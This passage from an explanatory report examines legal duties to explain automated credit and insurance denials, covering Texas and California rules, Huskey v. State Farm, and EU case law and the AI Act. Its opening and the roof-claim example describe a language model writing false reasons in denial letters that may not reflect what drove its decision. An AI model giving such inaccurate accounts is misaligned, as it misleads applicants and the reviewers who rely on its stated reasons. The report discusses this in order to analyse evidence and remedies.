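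A false reason in a denial letter is weaker evidence of intent when a language model wrote the letter than when a person did. The model may have produced the false reason without anybody at the company knowing, so the company can say it believed the letter. This defence weakens once an audit has shown staff that the reasons are false. A single stated reason is therefore poor proof of intent, but it can justify a demand for the company's tests and records.

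Comparing matched cases could also help. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, but the agency left the question to the courts. Few people outside a lender see enough decisions to measure such a gap. An applicant sees only one letter, although government examiners can ask for the lender's files. Agarwal and colleagues could make their comparisons because mortgage lenders report reason codes. Small-business lending will be harder to study because a May 2026 rule removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

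### Reasons for insurance denials

American states do most insurance regulation, and their claims rules generally require insurers to explain a denial. The Texas Insurance Code requires an insurer that rejects a claim to state its reasons. It also considers it unfair for an insurer not to promptly give a reasonable explanation of the basis in the policy for the denial, in relation to the facts or the law.

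"Historical claim patterns in this area" would probably fail that test, since a home insurance policy does not exclude storm damage because neighbours have made many claims. "Gradual wear" would look acceptable, because policies commonly exclude it. The rule therefore gives an insurer a reason to cite wear even if the area's history led to the denial. If the roof was sound before the storm, that explanation is false, and the owner can challenge it with her own inspector's report. She then has a better chance of overturning this denial, but she loses the clue that the model relied on her area.

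#### Texas's expectations for AI

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (12 June 2026) says that existing insurance law applies to any decision that AI makes or supports, including when an outside company works for the insurer. Such decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The laws it lists include a ban on refusing or limiting coverage because of race or geographic location, among other grounds. It is debatable whether denying a single claim because of geographic location counts as limiting coverage.

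The department also expects a person to review and agree with every consequential AI decision before the insurer acts on it, but it does not specify what that person should see. In the experiments described earlier, people corrected fewer of a model's stereotyped errors when the highlighted reasons looked relevant. A reviewer who sees only the reason "gradual wear" could approve the denial in good faith and meet the department's expectation.

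The department, unlike the homeowner, could compare many claims. It says it may ask about an insurer's governance, internal controls and specific uses of AI, and it encourages companies to test for bias. But it prescribes no test or documents, so an insurer might have no matched cases to hand over. That may change, since the insurance standard-setting organisation is piloting a tool for auditing AI discrimination, according to Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

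#### Health claims

Rules for health insurance are stricter. As the bulletin notes, Texas prohibits using AI to make an adverse determination in utilization review, the process in which an insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary. Since 2025, California law has allowed only licensed clinicians to make such denials and has prohibited AI tools from basing a determination solely on a group dataset.

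A similar rule for home insurance would help with the roof claim, because the neighbours' claims are group data. Still, it would not guarantee a faithful denial letter. If a model summarised the patient's file or the roof inspection before a person decided, that person could give an honest reason without knowing what the summary had left out.

### The State Farm case

*Huskey v. State Farm*, the lawsuit by Black homeowners, concerns what happens before an insurer decides a claim. According to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Dismisses Some but Not All Causes of Action Against Insurer* (2023), the plaintiffs allege that State Farm took longer to process Black homeowners' claims, demanded more paperwork and provided less coverage. They blame algorithms that predict fraud. The complaint, as Courthouse News quotes it, also objects to insurers' use of "age and home value as a proxy for race".

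A duty to explain denials would not cover much of this, because an owner who has to send three more documents and wait another month may still be paid in the end, and she would then receive no denial letter.

The plaintiffs' main statistics came from a YouGov survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, although Law & Crime attributed their figures to State Farm's own data. A survey can reveal differences in how people remember being treated, but unlike a matched-pair test, it can't show whether some of the gap came from differences between the claims.

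Judge Virginia Kendall ruled in September 2023 that the survey evidence and the alleged link to the algorithms were together enough for a disparate impact claim to proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reports that she dismissed two other claims under the Fair Housing Act. She dismissed one under the ban on making homes "unavailable" because the plaintiffs had not shown that State Farm made homes unavailable, and one under the provision on real-estate transactions because it does not cover insurers. She allowed the claim of discrimination in services connected with housing because she found home insurance closely enough related to housing sales.

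State Farm also argued that a federal law protecting state insurance regulation blocked the whole suit. Judge Kendall rejected this argument but left open whether it could succeed later. Because the plaintiffs rely on the Fair Housing Act, the 2026 change to Regulation B does not affect their claim.

Getting evidence about the algorithms has been slow. In February 2024 the court limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the tools that separate possibly fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' request to make the company hand over more evidence. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began. The plaintiffs need a court's help to compare claims that State Farm is in the best position to compare itself.

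### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company might try to avoid the duty to explain by having a person approve each decision, so human review of the kind Texas expects could weaken a European's claim to an explanation, unless the reviewer mostly follows the model.

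In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

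The words "actually applied" rule out a reason that reads well but doesn't reflect how the decision was made. The Court's suggestion is also similar to rerunning the roof claim. A company can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but it must then show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data protection authorities can also investigate a company's wider practices, while the person learns only about their own case.

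The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if the decision was not fully automated. The Act does not expressly require the explanation to match what drove the model, though a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. The right covers decisions based on certain high-risk uses of AI, including credit checks, hiring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but it does not cover home insurance claims.

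The Act as passed in 2024 set this right to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed high-risk systems until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal did not mention the right to an explanation, but the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which was among the rules to be postponed. The amended Act gives the date that applies.

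A European homeowner with the roof claim would therefore have to rely on data protection law. If the insurer's model had decided the claim alone, she could ask whether a different address would have changed the result. The answer could show that her area mattered, but it wouldn't show how the insurer treated similar roofs elsewhere.
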